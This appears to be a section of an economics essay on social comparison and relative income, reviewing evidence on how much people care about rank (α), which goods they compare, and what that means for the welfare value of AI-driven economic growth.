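In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) tested social comparison with an experiment at the University of California. The university discloses its salaries because it is a public employer, and a new website listed what each employee earned. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of staff about the site, then surveyed everyone about their job satisfaction and plans to look for other work. The message doubled the share of staff who used the site, and the great majority of new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

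Staff who earned less than the median for their occupation and department became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more of them said they were likely to look for a new one. Staff above the median were no more satisfied than before. These responses depended more on a person's pay rank than on the size of the gap in dollars.

Adaptation can't explain this, since nobody's pay had changed. But the result doesn't fit the simple comparison formula either. That formula implies that someone who learns they earn more than average should gain as much as someone equally far below it loses, but the news made some people unhappier and nobody happier. Similarly, the economist Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that Germans are less satisfied when people of similar age and education earn more than they do, and that upward comparisons matter more than downward ones.

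The California study also has limits as evidence about growth. It measured job satisfaction, and a person who finds out that a colleague earns more may feel cheated by their employer or realise that they could ask for more money. Neither is quite the same as minding a neighbour's larger house. The survey also doesn't show how long the reaction to the news lasts.

Norway provides a larger and longer test. Norwegian tax records have long been public, but consulting them took some effort until 2001, when they became easy to search online and anyone could look up the income of a neighbour, colleague or relative. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The happiness gap grew by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent.

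Again, incomes hadn't changed, only what people knew about them. The surveys continued for more than a decade, so the estimate captures more than a first reaction, and it covers life in general rather than work. The wider happiness gap between rich and poor doesn't show whether Norwegians became less happy overall. The rich may have gained as much as the poor lost, or only one group's happiness may have changed. The effect also need not come from envy. Once incomes were visible, people may have treated rich neighbours with more respect and poor ones with less. That would still be an effect of relative income, but it would come from how people treat each other rather than how they feel about their own rank.

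### Who people compare themselves with

Each of these studies needs a reference group, the people with whom a person compares their income, and most simply assume one. Luttmer used everyone in an area of 150,000 people, Card and colleagues used people in the same department and occupation, and Ferrer-i-Carbonell used people of the same age and education in the same part of Germany. Luttmer's results give some support to the idea that people compare themselves with others like them. The happiness of people without a college degree fell when neighbours without a degree earned more, but hardly changed with the earnings of graduates, and the reverse was true for graduates. However, these estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

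How much growth improves welfare depends heavily on whom people compare themselves with. If they compare themselves with colleagues and neighbours, a national boom raises everyone in the group together, and comparison cancels much of the benefit. If they compare themselves with people whose incomes don't rise at the same time, such as foreigners or their own parents at the same age, the boom also makes them better off by comparison. An effect of neighbours' earnings on wellbeing shows that people compare themselves with neighbours, but it can't rule out that they compare themselves with others too.

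Choosing the wrong group can also bias the results in either direction. If a survey measures people's own income badly, the income of similar people will partly stand in for it, because graduates of the same age tend to earn similar amounts. Others' income then looks better for a person than it is, which hides some of the effect of comparison. But richer areas may have drawbacks that the researcher doesn't see, such as higher prices or longer commutes, and the harm from these would be mistaken for the effect of comparison.

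Luttmer found that people in richer areas were still less happy when he compared only areas in the same state at the same time. To account for local prices, he measured people's own incomes by the national pay in their occupations instead of their actual earnings. This reduced the effect of neighbours' earnings by about 40 percent, but the effect remained statistically significant. Local prices may therefore account for part of the main estimate.

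The most convincing test would follow people who stayed in the same place while their neighbours' earnings changed. Luttmer tried this, but earnings in different areas diverged too little over five years, and the estimate was too imprecise to be informative. When he included people who moved, the effect was about as large as before, but significant only at the 10 percent level. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing people in richer and poorer places, whereas growth makes the same places richer over time.

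Other people's success can also make people hopeful. In 1973, the development economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel. When the next lane begins to move, stuck drivers feel better at first because they expect their own lane to move soon. If it doesn't, they become angry. Claudia Senik found this hopeful effect in Russia in the 1990s, where people were more satisfied with their lives when others like them earned more. She argued that, with the economy in upheaval, people learned more from others' incomes about their own prospects than about their standing.

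*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) separates four ways others' income can affect a person: better public services, the cost of living, expectations about one's own future income, and comparison or fellow feeling. In American data from Gallup, people did better when median income was higher in their own ZIP code and worse when it was higher across their metropolitan area. Rich people in the next street may pay for a good school, while those across town mostly raise house prices. Luttmer's areas are larger than ZIP codes and smaller than most big cities, so his estimate could mix the two effects.

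Luttmer found hardly any effect on people aged 30 or younger. Hope may be one reason, since they can still expect to earn what their older neighbours earn. Luttmer suggests instead that they are less settled and pay less attention to the people around them. In either case, −0.21 is the sum of several effects, some of them positive. The effect of comparison alone could be stronger than that figure, or weaker if local prices matter more than Luttmer's check allowed for.

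The evidence that social comparison exists is strong. It comes from more than one kind of study, and the two studies of pay disclosure show effects that adaptation can't produce. The evidence for adaptation is more mixed. Germans seem to lose most of the benefit of a raise within four years, but Swedish lottery winners keep theirs for more than a decade. Neither set of studies measures what happens when everyone becomes much richer at once, so that effect has to be inferred from their results.

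### Who pays for the effect

If growth adds little to happiness, it matters whether comparison or adaptation is responsible, because the two differ in whose happiness is reduced and in whether the people making the decisions have a reason to take that loss into account.

When people compare incomes, one person's higher earnings make others less happy. In a group of 100 people with equal incomes who follow the comparison formula from the beginning of this section, someone who works longer hours and earns 10 percent more gains about 0.09 points of happiness. The group's average income rises by 0.1 percent, so each of the other 99 loses about 0.001 points, too little to notice. Together they lose about 0.1 points, which cancels the gain, but the person who works more has no reason to consider these losses. If all 100 do the same, they work longer hours and are no happier than before.

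Economists treat this positional externality like pollution. A consumption tax normally discourages useful work, but if each person's spending makes others worse off, the tax also reduces harm that the spender ignores. Luttmer concludes that the harm to neighbours may be about as large as the benefit to the earner, which would justify much higher taxes than standard models recommend.

Whether governments should count such losses is partly a moral question. Martin Feldstein argued that an increase in the incomes of the rich that takes nothing from anyone else is an improvement, and called people who object to it "spiteful egalitarians". On this view, policy should not protect people from envy or any other mean-spirited feeling. That is reasonable for envy, but less convincing when relative position has practical effects, as with the job candidates in Frank's example, who need a better suit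 because the others have one.

Adaptation reduces only the satisfaction of the person who adapts, so it needs no policy if people foresee it. Someone who knows that a bigger salary will feel ordinary in five years can decide whether five good years are worth the extra work.

People often underestimate how much they will adapt. Di Tella and colleagues cite research on patients waiting for a kidney transplant. Those who got one were later less happy than they had predicted, and those who didn't were happier. People who make the same mistake about money will work too much for their own good. That could justify giving them better information or protecting their leisure time, but not a tax to compensate their neighbours.

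The two mistakes can overlap. George Loewenstein and his co-authors describe someone who buys a small house in a wealthy neighbourhood because the address impresses people in their old apartment building. After the move, the buyer starts judging the house against the bigger ones around it. The loss comes from comparison, but the buyer bears it and could in principle have foreseen it.

The distinction also affects the value of life in Jones's calculation. Workers who expect to get used to the extra pay for a dangerous job will value it less and ask for more, so the estimate already includes any adaptation they foresee. It leaves out adaptation they don't foresee and the harm their higher pay does to the people around them through social comparison.

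## How strong the concern for relative income is

Adding social comparison to Jones's calculation requires a value for α, the share of a person's gain from an extra dollar that comes from moving up relative to others. Economists have estimated α by asking people to choose between imaginary societies, and by comparing how happiness responds to a person's own income and to other people's. Less direct evidence comes from studies of whether households spend more when the people around them do. The estimates differ widely, and each method has weaknesses.

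### Choosing a society for a grandchild

Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, asked Swedish students to choose the society in which an imaginary grandchild would be most content. In one pair of societies, the grandchild could earn $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. Asking about a grandchild was meant to stop the students thinking about their own circumstances.

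Suppose a student finds these two societies equally good. If utility rises with c/c̄^α, where c is the grandchild's income and c̄ the average, then

2,500 / 3,000^α = 2,300 / 2,000^α

Rearranging gives 1.5^α = 1.087, so α = ln 1.087 / ln 1.5, or about 0.21. If utility instead rises with c − αc̄, α is 200/1,000, or 0.20. A student who chooses the society with the lower average gives up $200 a month to put the grandchild above that average, so their α must be higher than about 0.2. A student who chooses the other society has a lower α.

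A single question can only show whether a person's concern for relative income is above or below a certain level, so the researchers asked several. They found that students had "a strong concern for relative income" on average, though most also cared about absolute income.

Alpizar and colleagues used the same method in Costa Rica, with seven questions about income. In society A, the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000 in the last. The point at which a student switches from B to A gives a range for α. Someone who accepts 270,000 in B but refuses 245,000 has an α between 0.25 and 0.5.

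The researchers excluded the 13.5 percent of the 325 students who gave contradictory answers. Among the rest, the mean α was 0.45 in the ratio version and 0.40 in the difference version, and the median was between 0.25 and 0.5. But very few students were close to the mean.

| α implied by the answers (ratio version) | Share of students (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 22% |
| 0 to 0.125 | 22% |
| 0.125 to 0.75 | 22% |
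| 0.75 to 1 | 4% |
| 1 or more | 31% |

The answers to the first and last questions are hard to interpret. In the first question the grandchild earns the same in both societies, and 22 percent of students preferred the one where everyone else was richer. They may have thought that rich neighbours bring benefits, or ignored the instruction to think only of the grandchild. In the last question the grandchild earns five-sixths of the average in both societies, but 100,000 colones less in B. Someone who cared only about the ratio would be indifferent, but 31 percent chose B. They may have cared about the gap in money, which is 60,000 colones in A and 40,000 in B, or followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the society where other people earn less.

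Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students did use rules like this, either to save effort or because they liked to think of themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status. The mean depends heavily on how much weight these students' answers get. The researchers assigned an α of 1.05 to everyone in the top group, which accounts for about 70 percent of the mean, according to the published counts. Leaving out the top group would lower the mean to about 0.19, leaving out the bottom group would raise it to about 0.60, and leaving out both would make it 0.30.

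The results also depend on who is surveyed. Women in the Costa Rican sample were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have an α below 0.25. Students of economics, law and social science cared more about relative income than students of technology and natural science. The mean among students at one university could therefore differ noticeably from the national mean.

### Dividing one effect on happiness by another

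Happiness surveys provide an estimate that doesn't depend on imaginary choices. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, show how α relates to the effects of a person's own consumption and of other people's. When a person alone gets an extra dollar, they gain the goods it buys and they move up relative to others. With r for relative consumption, as before,

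own effect = ∂u/∂c + ∂u/∂r · ∂r/∂c

When everyone else gets an extra dollar, the person gains no goods and moves down by the same amount:

others' effect = −∂u/∂r · ∂r/∂c

Dividing the loss by the gain gives the definition of α:

α = −(others' effect) / (own effect)

This division works if an extra dollar for everyone leaves relative consumption unchanged. That is always true if people care about the difference between their consumption and the average, and it is true for someone who consumes the average amount if they care about the ratio. Most happiness studies use the logarithm of income, and the same division works with the two log coefficients.

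In Luttmer's study of American neighbours, the effects after correcting for errors in reported income are 0.37 for a household's own income and −0.28 for its neighbours' earnings, so α is 0.28/0.37, or 0.76. The uncorrected effects, 0.12 and −0.21, give an α of 1.75, which can't be right because an α above 1 means that extra goods would make people worse off if they brought no status.

The impossible result shows how fragile the method is. The effect of own income is the denominator of α, so the errors that shrink that effect inflate α. High local prices also inflate α. If the 40 percent reduction from Luttmer's check for prices applied to the corrected estimates, α would be about 0.45.

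The international data behind the Easterlin paradox also imply values of α. When everyone's income rises together, each person gets only a share 1 − α of the gain they would get if only their own income rose, so α is one minus the ratio of the slope for whole countries to the slope for individuals. With the slopes that Sacks and colleagues found (0.3 to 0.5 for individuals, 0.3 to 0.4 between countries), α would be at most 0.4 and could be zero. Easterlin and O'Connor's World Values trend of 0.1, combined with Oparina and colleagues' slope of 0.4 for individuals, gives an α of 0.75. But the margin of error around the 0.1 is wide enough to allow any α from 0 to 1, and adaptation could also have flattened the trend.

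### Whether people spend more when their co-workers do

Survey answers may not match behavior, so some economists study what people buy. *Consumption Network Effects* (De Giorgi, Frederiksen and Pistaferri, 2020) uses tax records from 1980 to 1996 for about 757,000 Danish households in which both spouses worked. Denmark taxed wealth in those years, so the records include assets as well as income. The paper calculates each household's spending as its after-tax income minus the increase in its assets. It uses people at the same workplace as the comparison group, giving more weight to those with a similar occupation and education.

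Co-workers' spending can rise together for reasons other than comparison, for example when their firm has a good year. To get around this, De Giorgi and colleagues used events at other firms. Suppose a woman works with a man whose wife works at a shipyard. If the shipyard shrinks, his household has less to spend, but her own employer is unaffected. If her household then cuts its spending too, it is probably because his did.

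They found that a 10 percent rise in the spending of all the wife's co-workers raised the household's own spending by 3 percent. The figure for the husband's co-workers was 3.7 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Combining the two groups gave an elasticity of 0.33, with a standard error of 0.08. A simpler analysis, which ignored causes that affect both the household's and the co-workers' spending, gave only about 0.12. People seemed to respond mainly by changing how much they spent now rather than later. The data did not support another possible explanation, that co-workers help each other out in bad times.

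Drechsel-Grau and Schmid (2013), in *Habits and Envy*, found that in the United States between 1999 and 2009, households' spending depended on their own past spending and also responded when households they saw as richer spent more.

An elasticity of 0.33 doesn't mean that α is 0.33, because people can mind their colleagues' new cars without buying anything themselves. De Giorgi and colleagues describe this case in general terms, and log utility is an example. Since ln(c/c̄^α) equals ln c − α ln c̄, other people's spending lowers a person's utility by an amount that doesn't depend on their own spending. With log utility, households would therefore have no reason to change their spending in response to their co-workers', even if α were 0.9.

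With more curvature, comparison does change spending. In the ratio version with curvature γ, a 1 percent rise in others' spending raises a person's own spending by α(γ − 1)/γ percent. The Danish elasticity would then imply an α of about 0.66 if γ is 2, or 0.5 if γ is 3. In the difference version, the elasticity for someone who spends as much as their co-workers is α, so α would be 0.33. All three estimates assume that comparison explains the whole response, but people also copy colleagues for other reasons, such as hearing about a good restaurant, and this pushes the estimates up. Co-workers are also only one of the groups that people compare themselves with, which pushes the estimates down.

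### The estimates side by side

The table gives α in the ratio version unless it states otherwise. The values for Luttmer, Sacks and colleagues, and De Giorgi and colleagues are converted from their published results, because none of these studies was designed to estimate α.

| Study | Country and sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson-Stenman and colleagues | Sweden, students | Imaginary societies | Between 0 and 1 for most |
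| Alpizar and colleagues | Costa Rica, 325 students | Imaginary societies | Mean 0.45 (0.40 for differences) |
| Luttmer | United States, about 10,000 people | Happiness and neighbours' earnings | 0.76, or about 0.45 after allowing for prices |
| Sacks and colleagues | Many countries | Happiness within and between countries | 0 to 0.4 |
| De Giorgi and colleagues | Denmark, about 757,000 couples | Response to co-workers' spending | 0.33 to 0.66, depending on the formula |
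| Drechsel-Grau and Schmid | United States, households | Response to richer households' spending | Positive, not converted to α |

Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, give a higher figure than most of these. They write that up to 50 to 60 percent of the gain in wellbeing from extra income spent on consumption might come from increased relative consumption. They cite no source for this, though their previous sentence lists eight studies, including Luttmer's and the Swedish one, as evidence that people care about relative income. Several of the eight are happiness studies, which yield an α only after a conversion like the one above, so the figure probably comes from the questionnaire experiments.

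Alpizar and colleagues' paper, which isn't on the list, shows how such an experiment can produce a figure in that range. Their mean α was 0.55 for cars and 0.56 for housing, and lower for income as a whole. They also prove that the α for income is an average of the α for each good, weighted by how people spend the extra money, so a high figure for cars can't be applied to all consumption. Aronsson and colleagues' wording, "up to" and "might", also suggests that 50 to 60 percent is nearer the top of the range of estimates than the middle.

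### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Answers to hypothetical questions have no real consequences, and the questions may make people compare themselves with others more than they normally would. Alpizar and colleagues point out that a questionnaire makes everything equally visible. In real life a person sees a neighbour's car but not their insurance policy, and may have only a vague idea of what the average person earns. Students may also have answered according to what they think matters to people in general. But people who care about status may not want to admit it, so the bias could go either way.

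Studies of real behaviour face a different objection. *Economic Position Does Not Matter* (2002), a Syracuse University working paper, argues that no statistical model can reveal whom people actually compare themselves with, so an estimate is only as reliable as the researcher's assumption about that group. It adds that studies of social influence generally either fail to isolate it or find it negligible. The paper opposes a proposal to adjust the government's valuations of safety for relative income, but its objection applies equally to estimates of α.

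The Danish study, published eighteen years later, answers part of this. It still has to assume that co-workers are the right group, and De Giorgi and colleagues admit that some co-workers have no influence on a person while some outsiders do. But by using events at distant firms, it deals with the problem of shared causes much better than earlier work did. The effect it finds is small when one randomly chosen co-worker spends 10 percent more, raising the household's own spending by 0.03 to 0.05 percent. When all the co-workers spend 10 percent more, the household's spending rises by 3 percent or more. This is the relevant figure for an economic boom, which raises all the co-workers' spending at once.

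Uncertainty about the comparison group also affects how much of α to count. Aronsson and colleagues split the average that people compare themselves with into a domestic part and a foreign part. If α is 0.45 and 30 percent of the comparison is with foreigners, only about 0.32 counts when one country booms, because the foreigners don't get richer. If AI makes the whole world richer at the same speed, the full 0.45 counts. Foreign comparisons may also be getting stronger. Becchetti and co-authors, cited by Aronsson and colleagues, found that people are less satisfied the further their country's average income lies below that of the richest country in the region, and that this link has strengthened over time.

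Nobody knows whether α stays the same as people get richer. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner think the evidence, "although not conclusive", suggests it rises. That seems plausible, since a hungry person needs food whatever the neighbours are eating. But the Costa Rican students with richer parents cared less about relative income than the others. One explanation is that rich people compare themselves with other rich people, so a question about the national average doesn't measure their concern for status. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner also mention work by Moav and Neeman, who argue that poor people may sometimes care especially strongly about position, which could help keep them poor.

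If α rises with income, the later stages of a long AI-driven boom add less to welfare than a constant α would suggest. No study has measured α in a society nearly as rich as the one at the end of Jones's log case. Any calculation that uses one α throughout assumes that people's concern for position won't change.

### Values to use in calculations

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner conclude that the empirical literature gives no precise estimate of α, so it makes sense to use several values. Reasonable choices are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.75.

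The low value, 0.2, is about what the Costa Rican data give after excluding the students who always chose the lower-income society. It is also in the middle of the range implied by Sacks and colleagues. With this value, in the ratio version, doubling everyone's consumption would be worth as much to each person as a 74 percent rise in their own consumption alone.

A middle value of 0.45 matches the Costa Rican mean and Luttmer's price-adjusted estimate, and it falls within the range from the Danish spending data. The agreement is partly luck, because each of these figures could change substantially under different assumptions, but three quite different methods are consistent with a value near 0.45. At this value, doubling everyone's consumption is worth as much to a person as a 46 percent rise in their own consumption while everyone else's stays the same.

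A high value for α would be 0.75, which is close to Luttmer's estimate before adjusting for prices and equals the best estimate from the long-run World Values trends. At that value, doubling everyone's income would be worth only as much to a person as a 19 percent rise in their income alone. A much higher value is hard to justify. With an α of 1, extra goods would be worth nothing to people whose neighbours got them too, yet 44 percent of the Costa Rican students gave answers that put their α below 0.125.

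## Which goods people compare

Using a single α for all consumption ignores differences between goods. People may care a great deal about how their car compares with their neighbours' and hardly at all about how their smoke alarm does. If so, the benefit of growth depends on what people do with the extra income. The usual claim is that people compare incomes, cars and houses more than health, safety and free time. In Jones's analysis, AI can bring both more goods and longer lives, so the two benefits might need to be discounted by different amounts to account for comparison.

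### Choosing between two worlds

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the first option, which would give them half the purchasing power but put them ahead of other people.

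Solnick and Hemenway offered respondents similar choices about other things, each with a positional option that gave them less in absolute terms but more than others. People chose this option most often for attractiveness and intelligence, and least often for vacation time. They also chose it more often for their child than for themselves.

Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, extended the list and found health and safety among the least positional items. Other results appear in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, which collects the summaries of four such surveys. People compared good things, such as restaurant meals, more than bad things, such as unpleasant dental work or potholes. They also made positional choices more often for public goods than for private ones, which is surprising if status comes mainly from what a person owns.

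Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson estimated α for four items using a random sample of 335 Swedes. In the version they published in 2007, income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were much less so. They concluded that leisure might not be positional at all. They had concluded the same about car safety in an earlier version, *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2003), but the published summary makes the claim only for leisure, so people may still compare car safety to some extent.

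In the largest survey of this kind, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024, *Revisiting Positional Choice*) questioned 1,552 adults online in Germany and allowed them to say that they had no preference. For income, the choice was between €3,000 a month where others got €2,000 (the positional option) and €4,000 where others got €6,000. The positional option was chosen by 32.8 percent of people for income, 25.3 percent for leisure and 16.4 percent for debt. Children's IQ came just behind income, followed by children's school grades and housing wealth. IQ was the only item for which more people chose the positional option than the other one.

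| Study | Sample | Compared most | Compared least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway, 1998 | 257 people at Harvard | Attractiveness, intelligence | Vacation time |
| Alpizar and colleagues | 325 Costa Rican students | Houses, cars | Vacation, insurance |
| Carlsson and co-authors, 2007 | 335 Swedes | Income, cars | Leisure, car safety |
| Behringer and colleagues | 1,552 Germans | Income, children's IQ | Debt, leisure |

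Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, reused the Harvard questions in a French survey and got mostly consistent results.

The shares are harder to compare across studies than the rankings because they depend on the amounts in the question. In the ratio version of utility, someone with an α of one third would find the two Harvard worlds equally good, so about half of that sample put more weight than that on relative income. In the German income question the break-even α is only 0.26, yet just a third of people had a higher one. Part of the gap may come from differences between the respondents. Behringer and colleagues found signs that people dissatisfied with their income chose the higher absolute amount because they needed the money, so the German figure probably understates how much people compare incomes.

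They also checked whether positional answers come from comparison by asking people how often they compared themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to pick the positional option for every item except debt. The link was strongest for income and children's IQ. For leisure it was weak, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's satisfaction with their income or free time, or for their belief in hard work. The positional option in the leisure question meant working longer hours than the alternative, and people who believed that hard work pays off were more likely to choose it, so some of the 25 percent who chose it may simply have wanted to work more.

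People probably compare free time less than income. The surveys consistently show this, though most used small or unrepresentative samples. The evidence that people also compare safety less is thinner, and comes mainly from the second Solnick and Hemenway survey and the single Swedish question about cars. People do still compare these goods, since Alpizar and colleagues found considerable concern for relative position even in vacation and insurance.

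### Why some goods and not others

The most common explanation is that people compare what they can see. In *A Test of Conspicuous Consumption* (2011), the economist Ori Heffetz measured how visible different kinds of spending are. He asked a national sample of Americans to imagine meeting someone from a household like their own that spent more than average on one category, such as jewellery or furniture, and to say whether and how soon they would notice. In the resulting visibility index of 31 categories, cigarettes, cars and clothing ranked near the top, and underwear and insurance near the bottom.

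Visibility can change, though. When Norway's tax records became easy to search online, income itself became much more visible, and the happiness gap between rich and poor widened.

Another explanation is that having less of some goods than others do puts people at a practical disadvantage. A child with worse schooling than others will struggle to get a good job, whether or not anyone knows which school the child went to. Hillesheim and Mechtel tested both explanations in a classroom survey (*How much do others matter?*, 2013). Students rated each item for how easily others could observe it and for how much it harmed others in practical ways when one person had more of it. Of the two ratings, only practical harm helped explain which items the students compared.

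The two explanations lead to different predictions for health. People cannot usually see a neighbour's cholesterol level, so health should rank low on visibility. But a healthier worker may win a promotion, so health could bring a practical advantage. The surveys that rank health among the least positional goods suggest that this advantage is small, or that few people think of it when they answer.

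### When people compare one good and not another

In 1985, Robert Frank showed that if people compare how much they have with how much others have for one good but not another, they spend too much on the first.

Suppose that everyone has $60,000 to divide between housing, h, and safety, s. Safety includes things like a safer car, and also the pay a person gives up by choosing a less dangerous job. People compare houses but not safety, so their utility is

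u = ln(h / h̄^α) + ln s

where h̄ is the average spending on housing and housing's α is 0.5.

One person can't change average housing spending, h̄, so they treat it as given. An extra dollar on housing adds 1/h to their utility, and an extra dollar on safety adds 1/s, so they spend $30,000 on each. α doesn't affect the decision, because the comparison term depends only on what other people do. Everyone else reasons the same way, so average housing spending is also $30,000.

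Now suppose that everyone could agree on a division in advance. Their housing would always equal the average, and utility would become

u = (1 − α) ln h + ln s

Under the agreement, an extra dollar on housing adds only 0.5/h to utility, because everyone else's house improves as well. The best division is $20,000 on housing and $40,000 on safety. Each person's house is still as good as the average one, and everyone is safer. Without the agreement, each person would need about $63,500 to be equally well off.

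No one can reach the better division of spending alone, because a person who cut their housing to $20,000 while others stayed at $30,000 would lose more from the smaller house than they gained from the extra safety. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank therefore proposes a policy remedy modelled on the charges that governments impose on polluters. In the example, a tax that doubled the price of housing would lead people to choose the better division, provided the government returned the money to them.

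If people compared safety as much as housing, the factor (1 − α) would apply to both goods and cancel out, and the equal split would be best. Frank therefore needs evidence that people compare some goods more than others.

In the example, if everyone's budget doubles, spending on each good doubles, and each person gains three-quarters of the utility they would gain if only their own budget doubled. The α for consumption as a whole is therefore 0.25, because half the extra money goes to a good with an α of 0.5 and half to a good with an α of 0. Dividing the budget badly makes people worse off at every level of income, but with this formula it doesn't change how much utility further growth adds. That gain changes only if the share of spending on comparable goods changes.

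### Free time and dangerous jobs

The same argument applies to free time, since someone who works an extra shift gives up hours, which few people compare, to earn income, which many people compare.

Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, tested whether comparison with peers makes people favor income over free time. In the experiment, German university students imagined a future relative who earned €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week, and whose employer offered either €4,000 more a year or five fewer hours a week. In one version, half the relative's peers had taken the money and half the time, so taking the money would put him above the average income and taking the time would put him below it. In the other version, the student made one choice for the relative and all his peers. The money was chosen by 47 percent of students in the first version and 36 percent in the second.

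The peers were evenly divided, which avoided a weakness of some earlier experiments, where participants could copy the majority. At least a week later, Obst also asked the students a question like Solnick and Hemenway's. Students who gave the positional answer had shifted more between the two versions, which suggests that the two methods measure the same concern. The choices were hypothetical, but Obst cites work by Mas and Pallais showing that people's stated preferences about working hours closely match their real decisions.

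The 11-point gap is what Frank's argument predicts, but it also means that comparison changed the answers of only a minority of students. The 36 percent who wanted the money even when everyone would get it weren't responding to status.

Obst then told the students which of 19 categories the extra money would pay for. The effects were strongest for clothing and shoes, food, education, health and private pensions. Under the usual claim, the gap should have been largest for things like cars and jewellery and smallest for health. Neither the students' ratings of visibility nor their ratings of practical harm predicted which categories had the strongest effects.

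This is the best evidence that people compare themselves with others on health, though it is open to doubt. With 19 categories, a few will show large gaps by chance. The health category included sports activities, so it covered gym memberships as well as medicine. People who hear that half their peers are spending extra money on health may also conclude that health care is worth paying for, regardless of status. And the experiment measured how much people would work to pay for something, not whether they would accept worse health in order to be healthier than others.

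Frank applies the same reasoning to dangerous work. A worker might accept a riskier job because the extra pay buys a house near a better school. If many workers do this, they bid up the price of those houses and all bear the extra risk, while the same number of children get into the good schools. Frank concludes that the extra pay workers accept for danger understates the value of safety, though other economists dispute this.

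### What people buy when ordinary goods become cheap

If AI makes most goods very cheap, the share of spending that goes to goods people compare could rise. Hirsch expected growth in general to have this effect. *Consumption Externalities and Social Services* illustrates his argument with houses that have a commanding view. As other things become cheaper, people have more money to bid for these houses, and their prices rise.

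Whether people then spend a larger share of their income on status depends on how quickly the value of having more of everything else falls. With the log formula for housing and safety, the shares never change. Suppose instead that the value of more ordinary goods falls faster, with a curvature of 2, while the status good keeps its log utility. People then divide their spending so that the amount of the status good equals the square of the amount of ordinary goods. Someone with 2 units of money buys 1 of each. If everyone becomes 55 times richer, as in Jones's log case, each person has 110 units and spends 100 on the status good and 10 on ordinary goods, so the status good's share rises from 50 to 91 percent.

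If the status good has an α of 0.5, the α for income rises from 0.33 to 0.48 in this example. The α for income can't go above 0.5, because it is an average across the goods that people spend extra money on. The Costa Rican survey put α at 0.45 for income and about 0.55 for houses and cars, so even if people spent every extra dollar on houses and cars, their α for income would rise by only about 0.1. For abundance to cancel most of the benefit of growth, people would have to spend their extra money on goods with a much higher α than houses have today.

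Heffetz found some support for the idea that richer people spend more on status. Visible goods tend to take up a growing share of spending as income rises, and visibility accounts for up to a third of the differences between categories in how spending responds to income. However, cigarettes rank near the top of his visibility index and are not a luxury.

Some goods may have a very high α, since people value them partly because others can't have them. Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász tested this in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024). People offered more for an item when the researchers barred more of the other participants from getting it. Randomly excluding some people from an auction also led the remaining bidders to bid substantially more, although fewer bidders normally mean lower prices.

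Being able to produce more of such goods doesn't solve the problem, since sellers have a reason to keep them scarce. A company that could make a million handbags at almost no cost might make a thousand and keep the price high. The experiments show that the motive exists, but they used small purchases in artificial settings and can't show what share of a rich society's income would go to exclusive goods.

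Scarcity and comparison affect different parts of Jones's calculation. Economists adjust consumption for prices, so real consumption doesn't rise when people pay more for the same seaside houses. If half of all spending went to things in fixed supply, the output of everything else would have to grow by 20 percent a year for real consumption to grow by 10 percent. Hirsch's scarcity is therefore a reason to doubt that growth will reach 10 percent, while comparison is a reason to think that 10 percent growth is worth less than it seems. Adjusting for both risks counting the same goods twice.

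People also don't necessarily compare the goods that are scarce. Ruan expects care, among other things, to stay scarce, but a patient benefits from an hour of a nurse's attention whether or not other patients get one too. More of that attention for every patient would make them all better off.

### Whether technology could make people worse off

Bosworth and Snower (2023) go further than Hirsch in *Technological advance, social fragmentation and welfare*, modelling how technological progress can lower welfare. In their model, people cooperate with those they regard as part of their own group and compete for status with everyone else. New technology makes goods cheaper to produce but can do little to shorten the time that friendship or childcare takes. As goods become easier to get, competing for status becomes more rewarding than cooperating, so people identify with smaller groups. They then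 lose some of the benefits of helping each other and face more rivals.

Richer people also have more goods that they want for their own sake, which makes them better off. Technological progress makes people worse off on balance only if status goods exceed a threshold share of total production. Bosworth and Snower hold that share constant as the economy grows. They call this assumption conservative because people who have enough food and clothing are likely to spend extra income on status goods such as designer clothes and luxury cars.

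Bosworth and Snower matched their model roughly to data for the United Kingdom and concluded that growth could reduce welfare there, but they did not show that it has. The result also depends on technology doing little for relationships. If AI greatly reduced working hours, people would have more time for friends and children, and the main welfare loss in the model would shrink. They recommend supporting communities rather than stopping technological progress.

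### Many hierarchies instead of one

*Polycentric status contests* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory. It starts from the same worry, that status contests become more prominent as basic needs are met, and examines how suppliers respond. When people pay more for a positional good, others have a reason to offer a rival one. If a town's only exclusive golf club becomes too expensive, for example, someone can open a sailing club or start a chess league. The model predicts that markets tend to split the worst status contests into competing hierarchies, make some positional goods disappear, and turn the most damaging contests into ones that benefit others. Governments, by contrast, often protect a single dominant hierarchy.

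Splitting a hierarchy into several doesn't by itself raise people's average rank. If 100 people divide into ten clubs of ten, ten people come first instead of one, but ten also come last. People gain if they can join the contests they are good at and care less about the others. A good chess player, for example, then doesn't mind having a small boat. This seems plausible for hobbies but less so for income, which affects where people live and whom they marry whatever clubs they belong to.

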